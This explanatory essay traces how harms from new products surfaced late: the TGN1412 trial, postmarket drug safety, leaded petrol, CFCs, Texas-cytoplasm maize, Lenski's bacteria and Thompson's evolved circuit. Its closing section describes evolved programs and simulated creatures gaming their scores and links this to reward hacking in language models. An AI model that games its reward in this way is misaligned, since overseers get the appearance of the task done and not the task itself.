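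TeGenero set the first human dose at about one five-hundredth, relative to body weight, of a dose that had done monkeys no apparent harm. On 13 March 2006, staff at a London hospital infused the drug into six healthy men at about the same time. *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* reports that all six fell ill within minutes. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. In at least four of them, several organs malfunctioned. All six survived, some with permanent injuries.

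In 2010 researchers proposed that TGN1412 had set off effector memory T cells, because these cells carry CD28 in humans. The human body keeps some of them after an infection, and they react quickly if the same infection returns. This is a better explanation than two early theories, which were contamination and a slight difference between CD28 in monkeys and in humans. The British regulator ruled out contamination, and *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* reports that the CD28 molecules are identical in both.

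Macaque monkeys also have such cells, but theirs lose CD28 as they mature, so the drug has nothing to attach to. Giving the monkeys ten times as much would therefore have taught TeGenero very little about this reaction. The company's 500-fold safety margin offered no protection because it was based on an animal in which the reaction couldn't happen. Laboratory rodents were no better a guide. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* points out that they never develop these memory cells because they live in clean cages and aren't exposed to infections.

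A diligent researcher in 2006 could have foreseen the general danger of TGN1412, but not its severity or its cause, the difference between monkey and human cells. TeGenero chose the drug for its powerful effect on T cells, and *Living in LALA land?* notes that researchers already knew such molecules could trigger the release of inflammatory cytokines. *From Discovery to Disaster* adds that the monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines and that the developers had done too few tests on human cells.

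An expert group under Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations considerably influenced later first trials in humans. In guidance issued in 2007 and revised in 2017, the European Medicines Agency advised developers to estimate both the dose that animals tolerate and, using human cells where possible, the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. If the methods give different doses, developers normally start from the lower one. They also treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next, which limits the number of people injured even if every dose calculation is wrong. With a day's wait in 2006, the drug would probably have injured one man instead of six.

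### What regulators learn after approval

A drug that passes all its trials may still have a serious side effect that nobody has noticed. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. For half of those 71, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

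The researchers counted 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. A boxed warning is the most prominent warning on an American drug label and usually concerns death or serious injury. A safety communication is a public notice about a new risk. In about 98% of these events, the drug stayed on sale and doctors were better informed about when to avoid it.

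Some of the risk was predictable from facts known at approval. Events were about 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs, and about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. But these events include only harms that someone noticed and acted on. Downing said the analysis couldn't show whether regulators were finding the right number (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

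A newer, larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same three kinds of event in 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that 130 (23%) had at least one, after a median of 12.1 years. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons, almost the same rate as in Downing's study. The lower overall figure doesn't prove that newer drugs are safer, because problems with the most recent ones have had less time to appear.

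The share of drugs with later safety problems also depends heavily on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but it included ordinary changes to label warnings. Only 6 of the 52 received a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons. *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals, 19 of them for safety, among 528 drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009.

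Doernberg's team examined whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power to monitor approved drugs had shortened the feedback delay. Among drugs with an event in their first five years, the median time to the first event fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But across all the drugs, the change in timing was not statistically significant, and the team could not separate the law's effect from other changes over the same period.

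The study also found that the first safety action took about eight times as long for drugs for rare diseases. These drugs have few users, so a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 may take many years to appear even once, and a clean record is weak evidence that the drug is safe.

Trials seem to predict average benefits better than rare harms. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 22 studies that measured how well drugs worked in ordinary use. The reviewers judged that none of the studies' results differed significantly from those of the Phase III trials. The studies had no comparison groups, so they could have missed moderate differences.

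### Replacing animal tests

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with those for antibodies like TGN1412. Developers would rely more on human cells, lab-grown miniature organs, and computer models. On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence, and the FDA will withdraw it if the public sends significant objections.

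Officials have justified the plan partly by pointing out that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval, a figure that dpa-AFX's *FDA Achieves Goals In Reducing Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026) repeats. This is weaker evidence against animal tests than it sounds. Suppose animal tests stopped every poisonous compound, and companies then took 100 harmless but mostly useless ones into human trials. More than 90 might still fail for lack of benefit, even though the animal tests had correctly shown that all 100 were safe. A fair assessment would also count the drugs that animal tests stopped, but few of those ever reach people, so nobody knows how many would have been safe.

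TGN1412 is a better argument for testing on human cells, because the monkeys lacked the feature that made the drug dangerous. But tests on cells also miss some harms. BioSpace's *Addressing the Regulatory Reality of Replacing In Vivo Models in Drug Development* says that no cell-based test can replace the standard check for changes in an animal's behaviour. Its author has an interest in saying so, because he works for a company that does preclinical testing, but it is hard to see how a dish of cells could show that a drug makes an animal stagger. Harms like thalidomide's depend on a developing embryo. Researchers now study them in zebrafish, which the FDA counts among its new methods even though they are animals.

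Regulators still lack a direct comparison between animal tests and the new alternatives. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Technology Networks' *Experts Urge Caution as FDA Moves Away From Animal Testing* that no studies have yet established that the new methods are at least as good as animal tests. The FDA's draft guidance from March 2026 describes how developers should validate the new methods. dpa-AFX's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance On Alternatives To Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026) mentions several cases in which a validated new method predicted human responses better than an unvalidated animal test, but a few successes aren't enough to calculate an error rate. One proposal is for companies to run both kinds of test side by side until they have enough results to compare.

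## Leaded petrol and CFCs: harm that appeared decades later

Leaded petrol and CFCs mostly harmed people whom nobody had thought of testing, whereas drug companies test a product on some of the people who will use it. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors (GM), led the development of both. Tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, stopped engines from knocking, and CFCs replaced the poisonous gases in refrigerators. Both products did what Midgley's team wanted, but their effects outside engines and refrigerators took decades to measure.

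### The search for an anti-knock additive

A petrol engine is more efficient if it compresses the fuel and air more before they burn. Too much compression makes some of the mixture explode at the wrong moment, which causes a knocking noise, wastes power and can damage the engine. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, looked for a remedy from 1916. They tried one additive after another at GM's laboratories in Dayton, Ohio, and found several that worked before they got to tetraethyl lead on 9 December 1921.

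Two to four grams of the lead additive treated a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny. Midgley's team had found at least one additive that was technically better. Ethyl alcohol also stopped knocking, but it had to make up 10–20% of the fuel. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. The team selected additives for engine performance and profit, so a poisonous one could do as well as a harmless one.

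The developers of leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous. Scientists at several universities wrote to warn them. One was the chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether tetraethyl lead might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied in December 1922 that the company had considered the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale two months later.

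### The deaths of 1924

The first victims were the workers who made the additive. They had to open the reaction vessels between batches, and they recovered parts by squeezing half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. In October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Kovarik's article gives the death toll there as five in one place and seven in another. His later account on Scroll.in gives six, plus 11 more deaths at GM and DuPont plants.

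Midgley told reporters that the workers had been careless. He poured the liquid over his hands and sniffed a bottle of it for a minute to show that brief contact was harmless. He also said that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled leaded petrol for over a year with no reports of illness.

That record was weak evidence, because nobody was examining the customers. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise lead poisoning in someone who had inhaled the metal.

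GM had some experimental results by then. The US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded petrol, under a contract that let GM control what the Bureau published and when. The Bureau reported that lead was unlikely to build up dangerously in the streets. But its staff had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate, so the experiment did not test the buildup that worried critics.

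### The Surgeon General's inquiry

On 20 May 1925, more than 100 people from industry and public health met in Washington to discuss the additive. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor who had found hundreds of cases of lead poisoning in Illinois industry, urged the companies to drop lead and find something else. Kettering and his partners replied that nothing else would do. Their private memos show that they knew of several alternatives, including blends with alcohol or benzene. Kovarik is a severe critic of the companies, but much of his case here rests on their own documents. (Benzene is also poisonous, so not every alternative would have been harmless.)

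The Surgeon General then appointed six medical experts, who had only a few months to reach a conclusion. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To estimate the public's exposure, they relied on a laboratory test by the Ethyl Corporation, the company set up to sell the additive. The test suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine, 15% ended up in the oil, and only 15% left through the exhaust.

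Simple arithmetic could have cast doubt on this result. A car that burned 500 gallons a year, with 3 grams of lead in each, would take in 1.5 kilograms of lead. If the result were right, more than a kilogram of that would have to stay in the engine every year. Lead may well have collected in a new engine for a while, but it could not have kept building up at that rate.

From these figures, Reed Hunt of Harvard made what he called a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Nobody measured the air in a street to check it. When the Public Health Service measured the air in three cities around 1961, it found between 1.4 and 25 micrograms, or 70 to 1,250 times as much. (Kovarik prints these later figures in milligrams, but this looks like a slip, because he makes the same one with a familiar workplace limit.) Traffic had grown a great deal by then, so the gap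 isn't all due to Hunt's method.

In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also noted that the workers had been exposed only briefly, and warned that wider use might create new hazards and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It asked for the investigation to continue. For the next forty years, people paid by the lead industry did nearly all the research.

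### Kehoe and Patterson

Robert Kehoe was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and ran a university laboratory in Cincinnati. He had volunteers eat or breathe lead for months or years, and concluded that adults showed no clear symptoms below 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. For children he put the threshold at 60. He also argued that lead in the body was natural, since people had always taken some in from food and water.

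Kehoe was right that everyone he tested had lead in their blood. But they all lived in a world that industry had already polluted, so he had no unexposed group to compare them with.

The geochemist Clair Patterson came across this problem while using lead in meteorites to date the Earth. Lead from the air, water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he found that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments later supported his finding, because layers from before the industrial revolution contained much less lead than recent ones. The older layers gave scientists the unexposed comparison that Kehoe had lacked.

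Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and called him "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing the paper so that others could refute it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job.

### The phase-out

American law forced lead out of petrol partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. GM wanted to fit these converters to exhaust pipes to make the large cuts in other pollutants that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required.

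The evidence of harm to health was still weak when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its own limits in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would publicly support the proposal. The Ethyl Corporation sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, ruling that the EPA could act as a precaution without proof of actual harm. The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Other countries followed over several decades. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

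Young American children had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the mid-1970s and 3.6 by 1996, a fall of 78%. Other sources of lead were also declining, but Kovarik reports similar drops in many other countries as they phased out leaded petrol. The average child of the 1970s was safe by Kehoe's standard but had lead poisoning by the 10-microgram standard that American officials adopted in the early 1990s.

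The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues looked for effects at these lower levels. They collected teeth from 2,500 primary school children, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background and other differences. One study can't rule out every other explanation, but researchers in other countries found the same pattern.

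Deaths are harder to estimate. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA study that found lead-related heart disease may have killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. As with the painkiller rofecoxib, nobody can count these deaths directly. The EPA's analysts used a national health survey to estimate how much lead raises blood pressure, then used long-running heart studies to estimate how many deaths the extra pressure caused, so an error in either step would change the result. The UN Environment Programme has publicised a worldwide figure of 1.2 million premature deaths avoided each year, which is even rougher because it extends national estimates to countries with much less data.

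### Why CFCs seemed safe

In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Midgley's team set out in 1928 to find a coolant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and soon settled on a CFC. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it.

This resembled his demonstration with tetraethyl lead, except that CFCs were safe to breathe in small amounts. Both demonstrations tested only whether a brief exposure would visibly hurt one man.

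CFCs are safe indoors because their molecules hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain doesn't wash them out. Over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where a small amount of ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and release chlorine.

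Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this warning in 1974, as *Okoljski uspeh*, a Slovenian news article, recounts. The chlorine attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a free oxygen atom, after which the chlorine can react with another ozone molecule. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen.

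The stratosphere contains a few parts per billion of chlorine and a few parts per million of ozone, so if each chlorine atom destroyed one ozone molecule, chlorine would remove about a thousandth of the ozone. But each atom can destroy ozone repeatedly, in a cycle. If its chance of leaving the cycle for good is $q$ per round, it destroys $1/q$ ozone molecules on average. A common estimate is 100,000 molecules per atom, which corresponds to a $q$ of 1 in 100,000.

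### The ozone hole

In the decade after 1974, forecasts of the eventual loss ranged from a few per cent to about a fifth of the world's ozone. The forecasters expected a gradual decline, mostly high in the stratosphere. Some governments acted on the forecasts alone, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third, from roughly 300 Dobson units to 200. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) The loss was already much larger than anyone had forecast, and it was in a place where nobody had forecast it.

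The models had left out chemistry on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the two compounds react with each other:

$$\text{HCl} + \text{ClONO}_2 \rightarrow \text{Cl}_2 + \text{HNO}_3$$

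Spring sunlight then splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms. Molina and Rowland's cycle would still be slow, because it needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the weak polar light. Instead, ClO molecules join in pairs, which sunlight breaks up, releasing their chlorine. The forecasters correctly predicted that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they were wrong about the size, place and season of the loss.

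Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole. The treaty, which every country has ratified, at first required only partial cuts in CFCs, but governments later tightened it to require a phase-out.

### A slow recovery

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. Their 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

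The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually powerful polar vortex had enlarged the area in which ozone could be destroyed. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

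The forecast dates also depend on how well countries control the remaining emissions. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 3.6%, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions at that rate would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, to around 2073. This is much later than WMO's date of 2040, probably because the 2073 date refers to the chemicals returning to their 1980 level, rather than the ozone itself.

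### Two kinds of delay

Feedback delay makes a harm larger before anyone tries to correct it. If sales of a product grow by 10% a year and its harm takes 40 years to appear, annual sales will be about 45 times as large by then ($1.1^{40}$). Many more people will also have jobs, machines and investments that depend on the product. (The Collingridge dilemma is a general version of this problem.)

Henderson predicted this for leaded petrol in April 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes him as saying that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was right about that, but he had also told reporters that one faulty car could cause mania along Fifth Avenue, and nothing like that became a common problem.

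A second delay begins once people stop using the product. If a gas survives in the atmosphere for an average of $\tau$ years, the fraction left $t$ years after emissions end is

$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

Some CFCs last about a century, so about 61% would still be in the atmosphere after 50 years. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* reports that by the 2022 assessment, chlorine levels had fallen only 11.5% from their 1993 peak. Lead leaves the blood much faster, which is why children's blood lead levels dropped so quickly, but it stays in city soil. A company that waited for clear evidence of harm before changing either product would have committed people to many more years of that harm.

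### Unforeseen, underestimated and overruled

Apparently nobody foresaw before 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and no reasonable test of a refrigerant in 1930 would have shown it. Scientists were only beginning to explain how ozone forms in the stratosphere, and they had no instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the open air. Midgley's team could have asked what eventually happens to such an unreactive gas, but probably no one could have told them. By the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock had a sensitive enough instrument, and he found a CFC over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Molina and Rowland could then work out where the gas would end up, and they did so within a few years.

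Ozone loss from CFCs was foreseeable, but the size and location of the ozone hole were not. In the late 1970s a chemist could have tested whether chlorine compounds react on ice, but few people had reason to think that clouds mattered in the dry stratosphere. British staff found the hole through routine monitoring at Halley Bay, where they had measured ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs. Their long record from the right place allowed them to detect the loss without a correct theory of how it would happen.

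Scientists foresaw the danger of leaded petrol, but companies and officials overruled them. Chemists could not easily measure very small amounts of lead until around 1970, so a study in 1925 might have missed the subtle effects on children that Needleman later found. None of the critics seems to have predicted those effects in any detail. But researchers could have measured lead in street dust, checked how much an ordinary car emitted, and followed the garage workers for ten years instead of a few months. The 1926 committee had asked for further research of this kind.

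The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs. The Public Health Service asked about leaded petrol in 1922, but the first federal limits on its lead content were due to take effect in 1975, 53 years later.

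## Maize, bacteria and evolved circuits: the results of selection

Midgley's team knew which chemicals they were selling but not where the chemicals would end up. People who rely on selection, keeping whichever variants score best, may know even less about their own product. Farmers improved crops this way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

### Texas-cytoplasm maize

American seed companies make hybrid maize by crossing two inbred lines, because the offspring yield more than either parent. A maize plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers lower down, so it can fertilise itself. To get only hybrid seed, a company plants the two lines side by side and has workers pull the tassels off one line before it sheds pollen.

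Texas cytoplasm made this work unnecessary because plants that have it produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and carry a few genes of their own. Maize inherits its mitochondria from the mother, so breeders could give the trait to almost any line by pollinating a sterile plant from that line, then doing the same with its offspring for several generations. After six rounds, only about 1/64 of the original plant's nuclear genes remain on average, but the mitochondria are the same. Restorer genes from the father of the final cross could then make the farmer's plants fertile again.

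According to *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial genomes of maize CMS-S subtypes*, this system accounted for about 85% of American hybrid seed until 1970. The country came to depend on one cytoplasm without anyone having to decide that it should, because every company had the same reason to save labour. The hybrids still differed in their nuclear genes, so the crop looked more diverse than it was.

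*Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* explains that T-urf13, the gene that causes the sterility, also makes the plants sensitive to certain fungal toxins. Breeders who selected for sterility therefore got the sensitivity too. This hardly mattered while the fungi in American fields made little of those toxins. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* describes southern corn leaf blight as a minor disease in the United States until 1969, when farmers began to see a new form of the fungus, race T, that attacked Texas-cytoplasm plants.

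In 1970 race T spread through the crop. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15% of the harvest, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives about 16%. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the other two. If the loss was 15% and nearly all of it fell on Texas-cytoplasm maize, those fields lost about 18% on average. As with the fleet of machines that shared a flaw, years of good results had provided almost no evidence about the risk.

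There had been some warnings. Bruns reports that researchers discovered the new form of the fungus in the Philippines in 1961. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a test during an outbreak of a different leaf disease, shortly before the epidemic. Researchers planted pairs of inbred lines that were genetically identical apart from their cytoplasm, and only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, warned of the danger in the spring of 1970, but companies had grown that year's seed the summer before, and it was too late to replace it.

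*Reconsidering the Lessons* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error by breeders. This seems about half right. No breeder could have known whether or when a dangerous fungus would arrive. But anyone who knew that most of the crop shared a cytoplasm could have predicted that a disease affecting plants with that cytoplasm would be a national problem, and the report from the Philippines gave a specific reason to worry.

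The damage appeared quickly and was fairly easy to correct. Plant pathologists had found the cause and a possible solution by late summer, according to Pataky, another Illinois plant pathologist. Farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, so companies could replace the vulnerable plants by producing seed with other cytoplasm and removing the tassels by hand again. Two years later, the average American yield was 10% above the previous record. A 1965 forecast of long-run yields could have been quite accurate without mentioning the epidemic.

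Breeders still use male sterility. *Comparative transcriptome analysis of isonuclear-alloplasmic lines* reports that the most widely used type is now type C, which resists this blight. Type C may not resist other fungi.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Breeders usually select for several traits at once and keep patchy records. Richard Lenski of Michigan State University set up a much cleaner test in 1988. He started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which have been kept under the same conditions ever since. The bacteria that leave the most descendants in a flask gradually take it over, without anyone choosing them.

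Every day a researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 generations ($\log_2 100$), before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, which it can revive years later to compete against their descendants. The researchers define relative fitness as the ratio of two strains' growth rates when they compete in the same flask.

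Fitness rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Lenski's group fitted the average over the first 50,000 generations with a power law,

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.095}$$

where $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. By this formula, fitness reaches about 1.46 after 10,000 generations, but needs another 50,000 to reach 1.72. The curve never levels off. The team also tried a hyperbola, which fitted the data fairly well but could never rise above 1.70. When they fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law predicted the later results accurately and the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

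In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the two curves on data that neither had been fitted to. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%, while the actual gain was 5.1%. The power law's prediction was clearly better but still about a quarter too low, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

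The formula works even if we don't know what the bacteria are doing. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between rival theories of how mutations affect one another, including theories in which they don't interact directly.

The curve also shows only success in that particular flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Three of the nine populations Lenski's team tested had become hypermutable, meaning their mutation rates had risen sharply. The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three populations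 had come to need it to grow at their best on glucose.

### The population that grew on citrate

Citrate could also serve as food, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on it when oxygen is present. Biologists treat this inability as one of the defining traits of the species. The bacteria therefore left the citrate in every flask untouched each day after the glucose ran out.

After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one of the twelve populations began to grow weakly on citrate. By generation 33,000 their descendants grew on it much better, and the population had become several times larger. No one could have predicted this from the fitness curve. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traced the change to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive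 when oxygen was present. The duplication put a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that was active in those conditions.

This might have been an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted the population from frozen samples taken at many points in its history and watched for citrate users to evolve again. None appeared among more than 8 trillion cells of the original ancestor. Samples from after about generation 20,000 produced them more often than earlier samples did, which suggests that some earlier mutation had made the change more likely.

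Later work suggests what the earlier mutations did. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one, in the gene gltA, that helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours, and happened to help the first weak citrate users survive. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* adds that taking in citrate had harmed the cells before they adapted to acetate. Mutations with large benefits had also become scarce by the time the first citrate users appeared, so a slightly better strain was less likely to lose out to a much better one.

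Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the change is rare or depends on history. They grew K-12, a different laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with citrate as its only food, and citrate users arose within 12 to 100 generations. When they copied Lenski's procedure but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. They attribute the long wait to Lenski's starting strain, B. The protein that brings citrate into the cell pushes out a smaller molecule, such as succinate. K-12 can take succinate back in and use it, but B has a broken gene and needs a second mutation to do so.

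They put the chance of both changes at roughly 1 in $10^{14}$ and estimate that about $10^{14}$ cells had lived by generation 33,000, so they would expect about one success. But they multiply the two probabilities, as if one cell had to acquire both changes at once. The weak citrate users came first and lasted for some 2,000 generations before the stronger ones took over. The calculation also doesn't explain why later samples of the same population produced citrate users more readily than earlier ones. Their experiments do show that growth on citrate is easy to get from another strain under direct selection, so its rarity is partly due to the strain and daily schedule Lenski used.

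A well-informed biologist could have listed citrate use as a possibility from the start. Minnich and Hovde point out that Barry Hall had isolated citrate-using K-12 in 14 days and published the result in 1982, six years before Lenski began. It would have been much harder to predict which flask citrate use would appear in, or that it would take fifteen years.

The other eleven populations still haven't done it. Michigan State University (2025) reports that the experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas in 2022 and continued there to 82,000 generations. In *Return of the coli*, Barrick (2025) announced in November that the bacteria were back in Michigan and growing again.

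### Thompson's evolved circuit

Biologists can study a bacterium's genes to see how a mutation works. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that he could not fully explain, even though it had only 100 simple parts.

Thompson used a chip whose connections software can change. Its cells perform simple logical operations, and 1,800 bits of memory set the operations and connections of the cells in a 10 × 10 corner. The circuit had to tell two tones apart, giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. A designer would normally include a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the waves, and many people thought the task was impossible.

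A genetic algorithm started with 50 random settings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played two tones in ten half-second bursts in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It then bred the next 50 settings mainly from the better ones. Running 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that the best circuit worked without visible error from about generation 4,100.

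Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He fixed cells at a constant value one after another and kept each in that state if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

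Human designers deliberately avoid such effects. They divide a circuit into parts that they can understand separately and limit how the parts interact, much as Hora built his watches from stable units. The algorithm had no such rule, so it could use any physical effect that raised the score.

This made the circuit efficient but tied it to the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures in the laboratory during those weeks, but began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of selection restored perfect performance there. He proposed to score future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that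 a circuit would have to work in all these conditions to be selected.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Thompson also had to take care over the score itself. Without some fine adjustments, a circuit that simply connected its input to its output would have earned points for doing nothing useful. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories from researchers who evolved programs or simulated creatures, and in many of them the variants met the score in ways that the researchers hadn't intended. (Developers of language models call a similar problem reward hacking.)

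Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This time he got creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, they toppled over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air and gave them scores almost ten times better than before.

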